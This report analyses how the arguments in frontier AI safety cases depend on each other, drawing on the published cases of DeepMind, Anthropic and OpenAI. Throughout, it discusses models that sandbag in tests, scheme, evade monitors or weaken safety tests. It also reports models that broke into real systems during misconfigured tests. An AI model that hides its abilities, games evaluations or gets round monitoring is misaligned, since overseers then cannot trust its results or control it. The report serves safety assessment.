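# How the arguments in a frontier AI safety case depend on each other, and how to estimate or bound that dependence

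## Safety cases and the arguments they combine

In a safety case, the developer of a system uses evidence and structured reasoning to argue that it is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and other fields. Since 2024 it has attracted wide interest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

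The developer typically writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release. A reviewer examines it, and a company board or a regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope sets the conditions the case covers, such as who has access to the model and which protections are running. The evidence includes test results and expert consultations, and the argument explains why that evidence shows that the system meets the objective. The system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

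Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from its first design to its retirement, whereas most of the AI work uses one to justify a release after development has finished. A case written that late can leave out choices about training, even though a single such choice may affect several of its arguments.

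### Claims, legs, confidence and doubt

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a model will not copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer during the next six months. An assumption is something an argument takes for granted, such as that testing revealed everything the model can do. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe a single line of argument, or leg, as assumptions, evidence and reasoning that together support a claim at a certain level of confidence.

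Here, confidence in a claim is the probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus that probability. The probability measures how strongly a particular person, perhaps a regulator who has to approve the system, believes the claim, so two competent reviewers can have different levels of doubt about the same leg. Confidence also depends on how much the claim asserts. Evidence that gives 99% confidence that software fails less than once in a thousand uses will give less confidence that it fails less than once in a million.

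In a case with several legs, each leg usually has its own intermediate claim, such as "the model lacks the skill to do this". The doubt about a leg is the probability that its intermediate claim is false.

### Inability, safeguards and propensity

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main kinds of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, is in jail, or is free and able to steal it but firmly committed to obeying the law.

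In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. To avoid testing the harm itself, a red team (people who play the attacker) designs harmless proxy tasks that the model would have to master before it could cause the harm. If the harm is theft of the model's weights, a proxy task might be finding weaknesses in a login system. The developer then trains the model on worked solutions and checks whether it still fails. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that such training brings out hidden ability.

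A safeguard leg corresponds to the jail. The model might be able to copy its weights from an unguarded server, but the developer isolates the server and monitors what the model does there. A red team that tries its best cannot get the weights out. This leg also relies partly on inability, because it holds only as long as the model and its users are not clever enough to evade the protections.

A propensity leg is an argument that a model would not cause harm even if it could. To support it, testers might give the model many opportunities to copy its weights and find that it never does. These results may not carry over to real use, because real circumstances may differ from the tests and a model may behave well only while it waits for a better chance.

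Names for these arguments vary between sources. Clymer and colleagues use "control" and "trustworthiness" for what this report calls safeguards and propensity, and they add a fourth category, deference to the judgement of credible AI advisers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on safeguards, then on propensity as models grew more capable. During such a transition, a developer may well have partial arguments of all three kinds, none strong enough alone, and want to know how strong they are in combination.

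### Alternative legs and required legs

How the failure of one leg affects a safety case depends on how the legs are combined. If the legs are alternatives, each is enough on its own, so the case fails only if all of them fail. If the legs are all required, the case fails if any one of them does. Legs are dependent when learning that one is wrong changes the probability that another is wrong. Dependence has opposite effects on the probability that the case fails in these two arrangements.

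In a hundred safety cases that each have two legs with 10% doubt, about twenty legs are wrong, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, about one case has both legs wrong and about nineteen have at least one wrong. If the errors always coincide, the twenty wrong legs fall in only ten cases, with both legs wrong in each. Complete dependence therefore raises the number of failed cases from about one to ten if the legs are alternatives, so that either is enough, and lowers it from about nineteen to ten if both are required.

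Dependence makes a bigger difference when there are more legs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a failure probability of 0.1, any one of which would prevent disaster if it worked. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 0.1, the same as for one technique alone. For claims that are all necessary, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that if they are treated as independent, every further claim with any uncertainty lowers the overall confidence. A long and careful case can then score worse than a short and careless one. The paper also doubts that the claims are independent, since the same budget, staff and research insights may lie behind several of them.

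Clymer and colleagues give general rules for both arrangements. For claims A and B that must both hold, the confidence is

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. If either claim is enough, it is

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)].

The conditional terms reflect how A and B depend on each other. If A and B each have 90% confidence and the failure of B has no bearing on A, then P(A | not B) is still 0.9 and the alternative arrangement gives 99%. If A always fails when B fails, then P(A | not B) is zero and the arrangement gives 90%, the same as one leg alone.

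Real arguments mix the two arrangements. Clymer and colleagues sketch an argument that an AI system is likely safe if it cannot replicate autonomously, or if its weights are secure and its actions on the server are well monitored. Either condition is enough, but the second requires both security and monitoring.

How a leg combines with the others also depends on who initiates the harm. When the model does, inability, safeguards and propensity are natural alternatives: the model cannot cause the harm, something would stop it, or it would not try. But a model with no inclination to cause harm may still help a malicious user who disguises the request, or who steals the weights and retrains it, so a propensity leg that concerns only the model's own initiative does little against misuse. Developers can widen the leg to cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its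 rules), which Clymer and colleagues count as a form of trustworthy behaviour. The leg then needs evidence about determined attackers, much as a safeguard leg does.

The same three legs are all required when the claim is broader. Suppose a developer claims that its model will cause no catastrophe of any kind. It argues that the model is unable to help with biological weapons, that safeguards stop criminals from using it for hacking, and that the model has no propensity for sabotage. Each leg covers a different risk, so an error in any one of them defeats the case. A reviewer therefore has to know the claim to tell whether three arguments are three layers of protection or three separate points of failure.

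### Two legs for a nuclear reactor

Engineers combined several lines of argument, or "legs", in safety cases long before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. The plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, included a primary reactor protection system that ran on computers and a secondary one that did not. In 1991 a minister told Parliament, in an answer printed in Hansard (*Sizewell B*), that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes the argument for the software as two-legged. One leg used indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process,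 and the other used direct evaluation of the finished product.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), a standard for safety-related software in defence equipment, suggested a different pair, logical proof and statistical testing. It became obsolete in 2005, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that it remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The catalogue GlobalSpec lists new issues from December 2014 onwards.

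Proof and testing complement each other because they have different weaknesses. A proof can show that a program does exactly what its specification requires, but it can't show that the specification is right. Testing can reveal a mistake in the specification, though only if the testers try the right situations. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how much confidence a testing leg can provide. If the software handles 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, one can have 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, provided that the simulated demands resemble real ones. (Software that failed on exactly one demand in a thousand would have about a 1% chance of passing every test.) If there is also a 1% doubt about that resemblance, and one cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the resemblance fails, the total doubt roughly doubles, to 2%. More tests of the same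 kind reduce only the statistical half of that doubt. A second leg with different assumptions offers a way to address the other half.

The idea resembles the design of protection systems. A reactor may have one protection channel that monitors temperature and another that monitors pressure, either of which can trigger a shutdown. Protection fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion. With arguments, an assessor rejects the safety claim if either leg gives an unfavourable result, and so accepts a false claim only if both legs wrongly support it.

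The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses a two-legged procedure, which consists of "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". Under ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), extra strength in one leg may reduce the evidence needed from the other, "but both legs need to be sound". Approval requires a good result from both, so a mistaken approval requires both to be misleading. In that respect, the legs work as alternatives. ONR still treats them as related. If the independent checks find a significant number of faults, the quality of the production process also comes into question.

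Nobody could say how much confidence the second leg added. Engineers had probability models for channels in a physical system, and had learned from them to distrust assumptions of independence. For arguments, Bloomfield and Littlewood wrote in 2004, there was "no theoretical underpinning", and Littlewood and Wright repeated the phrase in 2007. The legs were hard to compare because a proof supports a claim of perfection, while a test supports a claim about the failure rate. Their probabilities also expressed beliefs, which are harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve. Littlewood and Wright were sceptical of the simple calculation in which two legs at 90% confidence give 99% together. It multiplies the two 10% doubts as if the errors were unrelated, but a misunderstanding of what the software should do could cause errors in both the specification behind the proof and the standard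 by which testers judge the results.

### An example with three legs

In an invented AI example of the same problem, a developer wants to use a new model as a programming agent on its own servers. The developer claims that the model will not, on its own initiative, copy its weights to an outside computer during the next six months. Three alternative legs support the claim, and a reviewer has assigned a doubt to each.

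| Leg | Intermediate claim | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the skills to copy its weights out | 10% |
| Safeguard | Isolation and monitoring would stop an attempt | 5% |
| Propensity | The model is not disposed to make an attempt | 20% |

The case fails only if all three legs are wrong, and the probability of that is the joint doubt. It is about 0.1% if the errors are independent, and about 5% if they coincide as often as the three doubts allow. Nothing in the table indicates which figure is closer to the truth.

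The joint doubt can be higher than the probability of an escape, because a model with the skill, opportunity and disposition to escape might still not succeed within six months. A cautious reviewer would still count that as a failure and treat the joint doubt as an upper bound on the risk. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe while in use. The developer's joint doubt is either at that limit or fifty times higher.

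The errors could coincide if the model can tell a test from real use, because it might hide its skills in the capability tests and behave well in the propensity tests. The 10% and 20% chances of error would then overlap, perhaps almost entirely. The 5% estimate for monitoring might be no more reliable if the developer had tuned the monitoring on the model's behaviour in those same tests.

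## How published frontier AI safety cases join their arguments

Published safety cases contain little precedent for combining the three doubts in that example. Several have a single line of argument. Others have two or three, but the developers combine them by judgement and state the result in words such as "low" or "very unlikely".

### Early frameworks and single-leg templates

Clymer and colleagues proposed a general method for building safety cases in 2024. The developer first describes the whole system it wants to deploy, including the models, the software around them and the people who supervise them. It lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights. It then divides the system into subsystems, such as one AI agent together with the classifier that monitors it. Finally, it assesses the risk from each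 subsystem alone, and then the risk from interactions between subsystems. A diagram connects the claims, and the developer can assign each claim a probability and combine these into an overall estimate.

This method allows for dependence in its step on interactions and in the conditional probabilities of its rule for combining claims. The rule requires P(A | not B), which the assessor still has to estimate. The paper's own templates suggest that this value could be far from P(A), its value under independence. In an inability argument, the developer assumes that its red team is about as good as users and AI systems at finding ways to cause harm. In a safeguard argument, the developer assumes the same about finding ways around the protections. If the red team overlooks a strategy that a capable model would find, both arguments could be wrong.

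Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers examine a "risk case", which argues that the AI system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Whoever writes the risk case has a reason to look for faults that the safety case's legs share.

Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues left the choice of arguments to the developer. They consider this flexibility an advantage because developers can use whatever methods suit a particular system. They also expect an explicit argument to help outsiders spot shortcomings in a developer's risk assessment. One such shortcoming is an assumption shared between arguments, but outsiders can spot it only if the developer has written down what each argument assumes.

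The first detailed templates each had a single argument leg. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK AI Security Institute, uses proxy tasks to build an inability argument for cyberattacks. Every step is required, so an overlooked kind of attack, an unsuitable proxy task or a badly run test could defeat the argument on its own. Other researchers have since used the template to try out confidence calculations.

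*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a safeguard leg. In it, a hypothetical developer asks a red team to evade the safeguards on an AI assistant and records how much effort this takes. The developer then uses a quantitative model to estimate how much the effort required would deter people from misusing the assistant. The argument again needs every step, since a good estimate of effort is of little use if the model of attackers' behaviour is wrong.

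Each template has only one leg, so dependence between legs does not arise. It would if a developer used both templates for the same model, which would be natural when the inability argument starts to weaken. Both depend on how well testers can get the model to do dangerous work. Testers who underestimate the model's skill in the capability tests might also give up too early on breaking the safeguards.

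### DeepMind's two ways to rule out scheming

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann et al., 2025) makes a more ambitious inability argument. It argues that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The first step is the claim that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause such harm. One is stealth (reasoning about oversight and getting around it) at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and the setting in which it runs.

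In the second step, they claim that the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. They ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and no model they tested reached a worrying level of either. If harm requires both abilities, the absence of one is enough for safety. The inability leg therefore contains two alternative legs.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reject the first step. Robin Bloomfield had studied two-legged arguments with Littlewood more than twenty years earlier. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They looked systematically for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment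 or had published it only as research.

For each ability, the reviewers describe how a model could cause severe harm without it. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its context window (the text it is working from). A model with situational awareness but no stealth might manipulate staff into reducing oversight, or act openly if the people around it supported what it was doing. The reviewers therefore recommend replacing "or" with "and", so that the developer has to show the model lacks both abilities.

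This small change can have a large effect on the doubt. Suppose the inability leg in the invented example, with its 10% doubt, consisted of these two branches and their errors were independent. In DeepMind's version, where either branch is enough, each could have a doubt as high as 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. In the reviewers' version, which requires both branches, the same evidence would leave a doubt of 1 − 0.68 × 0.68, or about 54%. If the errors always coincided, the doubt would be 32% in both versions.

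The change also affects how long the case holds. Situational awareness makes a model more useful as an agent, and the planning and creativity needed for stealth are commercially valuable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the developer is working to create many of the abilities whose absence it relies on. A case with alternative branches survives the loss of one, but a case that requires both fails as soon as the model acquires either ability.

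The counterexample about the context window depends on what counts as the model. DeepMind could reply that a system whose prompt describes its surroundings does have situational awareness, so harm still requires both abilities. But DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, so its results would then be weak evidence about the system that people actually use. The example of manipulating staff is weaker, because persuading people to relax oversight is arguably one way to get around it. Harm with the support of the people nearby is a real gap. DeepMind's top-level claim covers severe harm by a misaligned model in general, but most of the supporting text is about scheming, and this hardly counts as scheming. The reviewers suggest narrowing the claim or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

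They also cite two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. Neither accident involved an attempt to hide anything, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. The CrowdStrike failure is still good evidence against one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, because it took only one change that had passed the normal controls.

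Even the version with "and" would not cover every route. If an employee gives an agent far too many permissions, the agent may be able to do severe damage without stealth or situational awareness. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider such mistakes moderately plausible unless the developer adds further layers of protection.

#### A safeguard inside the inability leg

DeepMind's argument also depends on oversight of AI being about as good as oversight of employees. DeepMind sets the threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans because, in its view, ordinary oversight has stopped everyone else from sabotaging the company. It acknowledges that oversight of AI may be weaker, particularly if people have to review large volumes of code written by AI. The reviewers add that tired staff, slow approvals and gaps in monitoring could also weaken it. Weaker oversight lowers the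 level of stealth a model needs to sabotage the company, so a model could become dangerous without gaining any new skill.

If the developer in the invented example had set its own inability threshold this way, its 10% and 5% doubts would be closely related, because bad monitoring could make both legs wrong. The safeguard leg holds only if monitoring works, and the inability leg would hold only if monitoring were good enough to make the task hard.

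The reviewers describe other faults that could affect both of DeepMind's branches. In deployment, prompts may supply some of the situational awareness by revealing details of the environment, and the software that runs an agent may supply some of the stealth by linking harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence. The model could also deliberately underperform in both sets of tests (sandbagging), and the reviewers found no proof that it had not.

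Over a longer period, a misaligned model that helps write monitoring software and safety tests could weaken both before its successor arrives. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising.

They judged the test results to be moderate evidence for narrow claims, such as that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but weak evidence for the broader claim that it lacks the ability in real use. They gave no numerical estimates in the main text, partly because the pieces of evidence overlap and are not independent. They also considered the stealth tests less independent than their number suggests.

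### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and also moderately confident that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It did not consider these propensity and inability arguments sufficient, so it also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with that level of risk, but only after consulting evidence beyond the report, and it disagreed with parts of the argument.

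Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more elaborate structure, with eight claims in its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. These claims correspond roughly to the three legs. Covert capabilities are skills for acting undetected. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in most situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in some.

| Claim | Content | Closest leg |
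|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Propensity |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Propensity |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Propensity |
| 5 | Mitigations are likely to work against known and context-dependent misalignment | Safeguard |
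| 6 | Mitigations are somewhat likely to work against unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguard |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Required by the others |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A separate risk |

The wording implies that the claims are joined in more than one way. Known, pervasive, context-dependent and engineered misalignment are different sources of harm, so the developer has to address all of them. For any one source, the legs work more like alternatives. For example, unknown pervasive misalignment leads to catastrophe only if claim 3 is wrong about the model and the mitigations in claim 6 then fail. Claim 7 is always required, because protections against the listed threats may do nothing about a threat that Anthropic has overlooked.

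For claim 5, Anthropic argues separately about reversible threats, irreversible threats, use outside the company, and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model holds back a little across a large amount of work. The measures it describes include security for the weights, isolated test environments, review of code changes, classifiers that block actions, and automated monitoring after the fact. Some of these can stop an action and others only help people discover it later, which is probably why the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm matters.

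#### Safeguards conditional on misalignment

Anthropic is more confident in its mitigations against known and context-dependent misalignment ("likely") than against unknown pervasive misalignment ("somewhat likely"). It therefore adjusts its confidence in the safeguard argument according to how the propensity argument has failed, which captures part of the dependence between them.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and a 40% chance that the mitigations would fail if it existed. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. The multiplication is correct even if the two failures are closely related, as long as the reviewer chose the 40% with a pervasively misaligned model in mind. If the 40% came from tests on well-behaved models, it could be much too low.

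#### Four reasons for one claim

Claim 3 rests on four supporting claims. Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with adversarially designed training. Anthropic also thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that training the models in question produced such misalignment, and "unlikely" given the results of its alignment assessment. The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four.

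Whether that step is justified depends on how much the four reasons overlap. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds and thinks that any one of the reasons alone would reduce the probability of misalignment to 20%, which multiplies the odds in favour of safety by four. If each reason provides separate evidence, the four together raise the odds to 256 to 1 and reduce the probability of misalignment to about 0.4%, but if all four repeat the same observation, it stays at 20%. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between. For example, experience with earlier models adds less if Anthropic examined them with similar methods that would have missed the same kind of problem.

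#### How sensitive is the alignment assessment?

The fourth reason also depends on the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is the probability that it would detect severe misalignment if the model had it. Suppose a reviewer initially gives severe misalignment a probability of 20%, and an assessment that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The probability falls to about 2% if the assessment's sensitivity is 90%, about 11% if it is 50%, and about 18% if it is 10%.

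A model with strong covert capabilities would be better at recognising the assessment and hiding its behaviour. The assessment could therefore have high sensitivity if claim 1 is true but low sensitivity if it is false. In the example, learning that claim 1 is false could raise the probability of misalignment from 2% to 18% with the same test results. The inability and propensity legs would then be weakest in the same situation.

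Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) may be more common, and that both capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale. Each of these limitations could affect more than one claim, as evaluation awareness could in the invented example. None of the headings for the claims and limitations covers how errors in different claims are related.

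The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find mistakes, but it adds little independent evidence about propensity, because a misaligned Claude might have a reason to approve the assessment.

#### What METR's reviews add

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a relatively lightweight review based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who work from a document can check whether its reasoning is coherent, but they have little means of independently measuring how sensitive an alignment assessment is. They also can't easily discover that two results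 came from the same faulty test environment if the document doesn't mention it.

METR had far more access for the section on automated research, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for that kind of risk. If they had, the low rating needs support other than the claim that they were still below the threshold. The review combines agreement about the level of risk with disagreement about a step in the argument, as happened in 2025.

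#### One incident, several legs

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

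These incidents counted against two legs at once, because the isolation failed and the models behaved in a way that Anthropic judged misaligned. The models also showed considerable skill at breaking into systems, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents are weaker evidence against claim 1. A reviewer who had treated safeguards and propensity as independent would have to lower their confidence in both because of the same events, and would have a reason to reconsider that assumption.

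Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the "low" rating with reference to the August report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the alignment risk update in the system card for the more recent Mythos 5.2 a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment. Such updates save work, but they also carry over to the next model any assumption that two claims in the original argument shared.

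### OpenAI's reinforcing safeguards

OpenAI can no longer rely on an inability argument for some cyber risks. In August 2026 it had early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach its safety policy's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names "three reinforcing safeguards". Monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that staff can respond, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, and security limits what the models can reach. In the invented example's terms, monitoring and security belong to the safeguard leg and alignment to the propensity leg.

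Monitoring, security and alignment are alternatives to each other only for some kinds of harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On this schedule, monitoring could stop a slow attack even if security and alignment had both failed. It would be too late to stop an attack that takes ten minutes, which only security and alignment could prevent. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That shortens the delay after a decision to stop, but people or software still have to notice the problem first.

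OpenAI addresses common causes of failure within its network security. It designed the controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable services that several parts of its research environment shared. The August document makes no similar argument about monitoring, alignment and security taken together.

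OpenAI's plans may connect the three safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and sees this as the way for all three safeguards to keep up with growing capabilities. This may well be necessary, since human staff cannot read everything the models produce. But if the defending model and the model it guards against were trained similarly, they may share blind spots or even goals, so a single flaw in training could weaken all three safeguards.

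In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to the journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment, real-time monitoring and internal review. They also ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. OpenAI lists this under alignment training, though it also matters for monitoring.

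OpenAI describes its protection in the November document as "defense in depth" and varies it by stage. During research it relies on isolated environments. For internal use it adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and for public release it adds protection against misuse. Because the legs change between stages, the faults that could affect several of them also change, so an analysis of dependence for the research stage may not apply to the public product.

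### The critique of missing dependence analysis

The general criticism of these documents is that they list several arguments without analysing how the arguments depend on each other. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of the DeepMind case. Their method requires a justification for each step of an argument, for example that the sub-claims are complete and do not interact, and they found such justifications missing. They also asked DeepMind for evidence that its layers of oversight are independent, since one fault might otherwise disable several of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, an earlier paper also with Stephen Barrett as first author, questioned whether the claims in a safety case are independent.

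The complaint fits some of the documents better than others.

| Document | Legs | How they combine | Treatment of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | All three, plus deference to AI advisers | Either way, depending on the claim | General rule with conditional probabilities, and a step for interactions |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | Hope that explicit arguments will expose shortcomings |
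| Cyber inability template, 2024 | Inability | Required steps in one leg | No second leg |
| Misuse safeguards example, 2025 | Safeguard | Required steps in one leg | No second leg |
| DeepMind scheming case, 2025 | Inability, with oversight as a premise | Two alternative branches | Some shared weaknesses listed, but reviewers found no case for independence |
| Anthropic pilot report, 2025 | All three | Partial arguments that support each other | Judgement in words |
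| Anthropic, August 2026 | All three | Alternatives for each source of harm, all sources required | Mitigations judged by type of misalignment, shared limitations listed |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Safeguard and propensity | Layers, partly alternatives | Common causes addressed in network security |

Developers have a reasonable defence for the older entries. The early papers sketched a new method, and it would be unfair to expect them to include a solution to a problem that nuclear engineers had not solved after decades of practice. The templates with one leg were meant to show how to build that leg. It is unclear whether DeepMind ever used its document to make a decision, and the document's authors published their tests and named many of the weaknesses themselves. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call the gaps they found typical of the field.

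A developer could also reply that its conclusion is qualitative. Anthropic does not multiply a 10% doubt by a 20% doubt in its list of claims, so it does not make the mistake that Littlewood and Wright warned against. This reply answers the charge of false precision well, but it is less convincing against the critique, because moving from four moderate statements to "very unlikely" also requires an assumption about how much the four overlap. That assumption is harder for a reader to find and challenge in a verbal judgement than in an explicit multiplication.

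The amount of work required is a more serious objection. The external review of the DeepMind case took about four person-months, and that case had only two branches. Anthropic's eight claims form 28 pairs, and larger groups of claims can also share a fault. No developer could examine every pair and group in depth before every release. But Anthropic could start with a pair that its own list of limitations already suggests, the claim about covert capabilities and the alignment assessment that a model with those capabilities might deceive.

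## What it means for two legs to depend on each other

People use "dependence" to describe at least four situations. Two safeguards may miss the same attacks. Two legs may rely on assumptions that are false together. For example, if a model has strong covert capabilities, Anthropic could be wrong about both its skills and its alignment. Two legs may also draw their evidence from the same tests, data or people. Finally, evidence gathered for one leg may refute another. These problems have different causes, so a developer who fixes one may not fix the others.

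### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

When two filters stand between users and a model, anyone with enough recorded attacks can count how often both fail. This kind of dependence is therefore about frequencies, and it arises mostly between protections within the safeguard leg.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on a small open model. These included a filter for unnatural text, a classifier that judges prompts and answers, and a system prompt that encourages refusals. An automated attacker tried to get the model to answer 100 harmful requests, optimising its prompts against each safeguard separately. The classifier stopped nearly everything. The other six tended to fail on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.585 between pairs. (Correlation measures dependence on a scale from −1 to 1, and is 0 for independent events.)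 But the correlation between separate runs of the attack without any safeguard was slightly higher, at 0.620. Most of the overlap therefore apparently came from the requests rather than from a flaw the safeguards share, since the model answered some requests easily whichever safeguard was in place.

Such a count does not measure joint doubt. In the invented example, the 5% doubt about the safeguard leg is the reviewer's probability that isolation and monitoring would not do what the developer claims, not the share of attempts that get through. If the developer ignored overlapping misses, the reviewer has reason to raise that 5%, but the misses are not evidence about whether the propensity leg is also wrong.

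### Assumptions that are false together

A leg's assumptions are either true or false of one particular model, and we can't count how often they fail over many trials. The probability that two of them are both false is therefore a degree of belief.

In the invented example, the inability leg assumes that testing brought out the model's best performance, and the safeguard leg assumes that monitoring would detect an escape attempt. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. This was a test of ability, so it does not show that the model behaves this way unprompted. Still, it gives a reviewer a single reason to doubt both assumptions, which might have seemed unrelated.

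*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that if a model may have held back, its test results are only a lower bound on what it can do. A developer can't respond by arguing that the model lacks the awareness to hold back, because the tests were supposed to establish that.

The propensity leg has the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports some evidence that they would not. However, a model might sabotage the research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. The institute's software mostly prevented the models from recognising the test environment, but the tasks themselves could still reveal that they were being tested.

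Having separate companies run the capability and propensity tests would not remove this dependence, since the model might recognise both sets of tests.

### Evidence from the same source

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes a case of shared evidence in biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw what seemed to be a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, under both electron and light microscopes. Biochemists then purified it and ran many tests on it. Most scientists now think that the method of preparing the samples, a step common to all of this evidence, created the structure.

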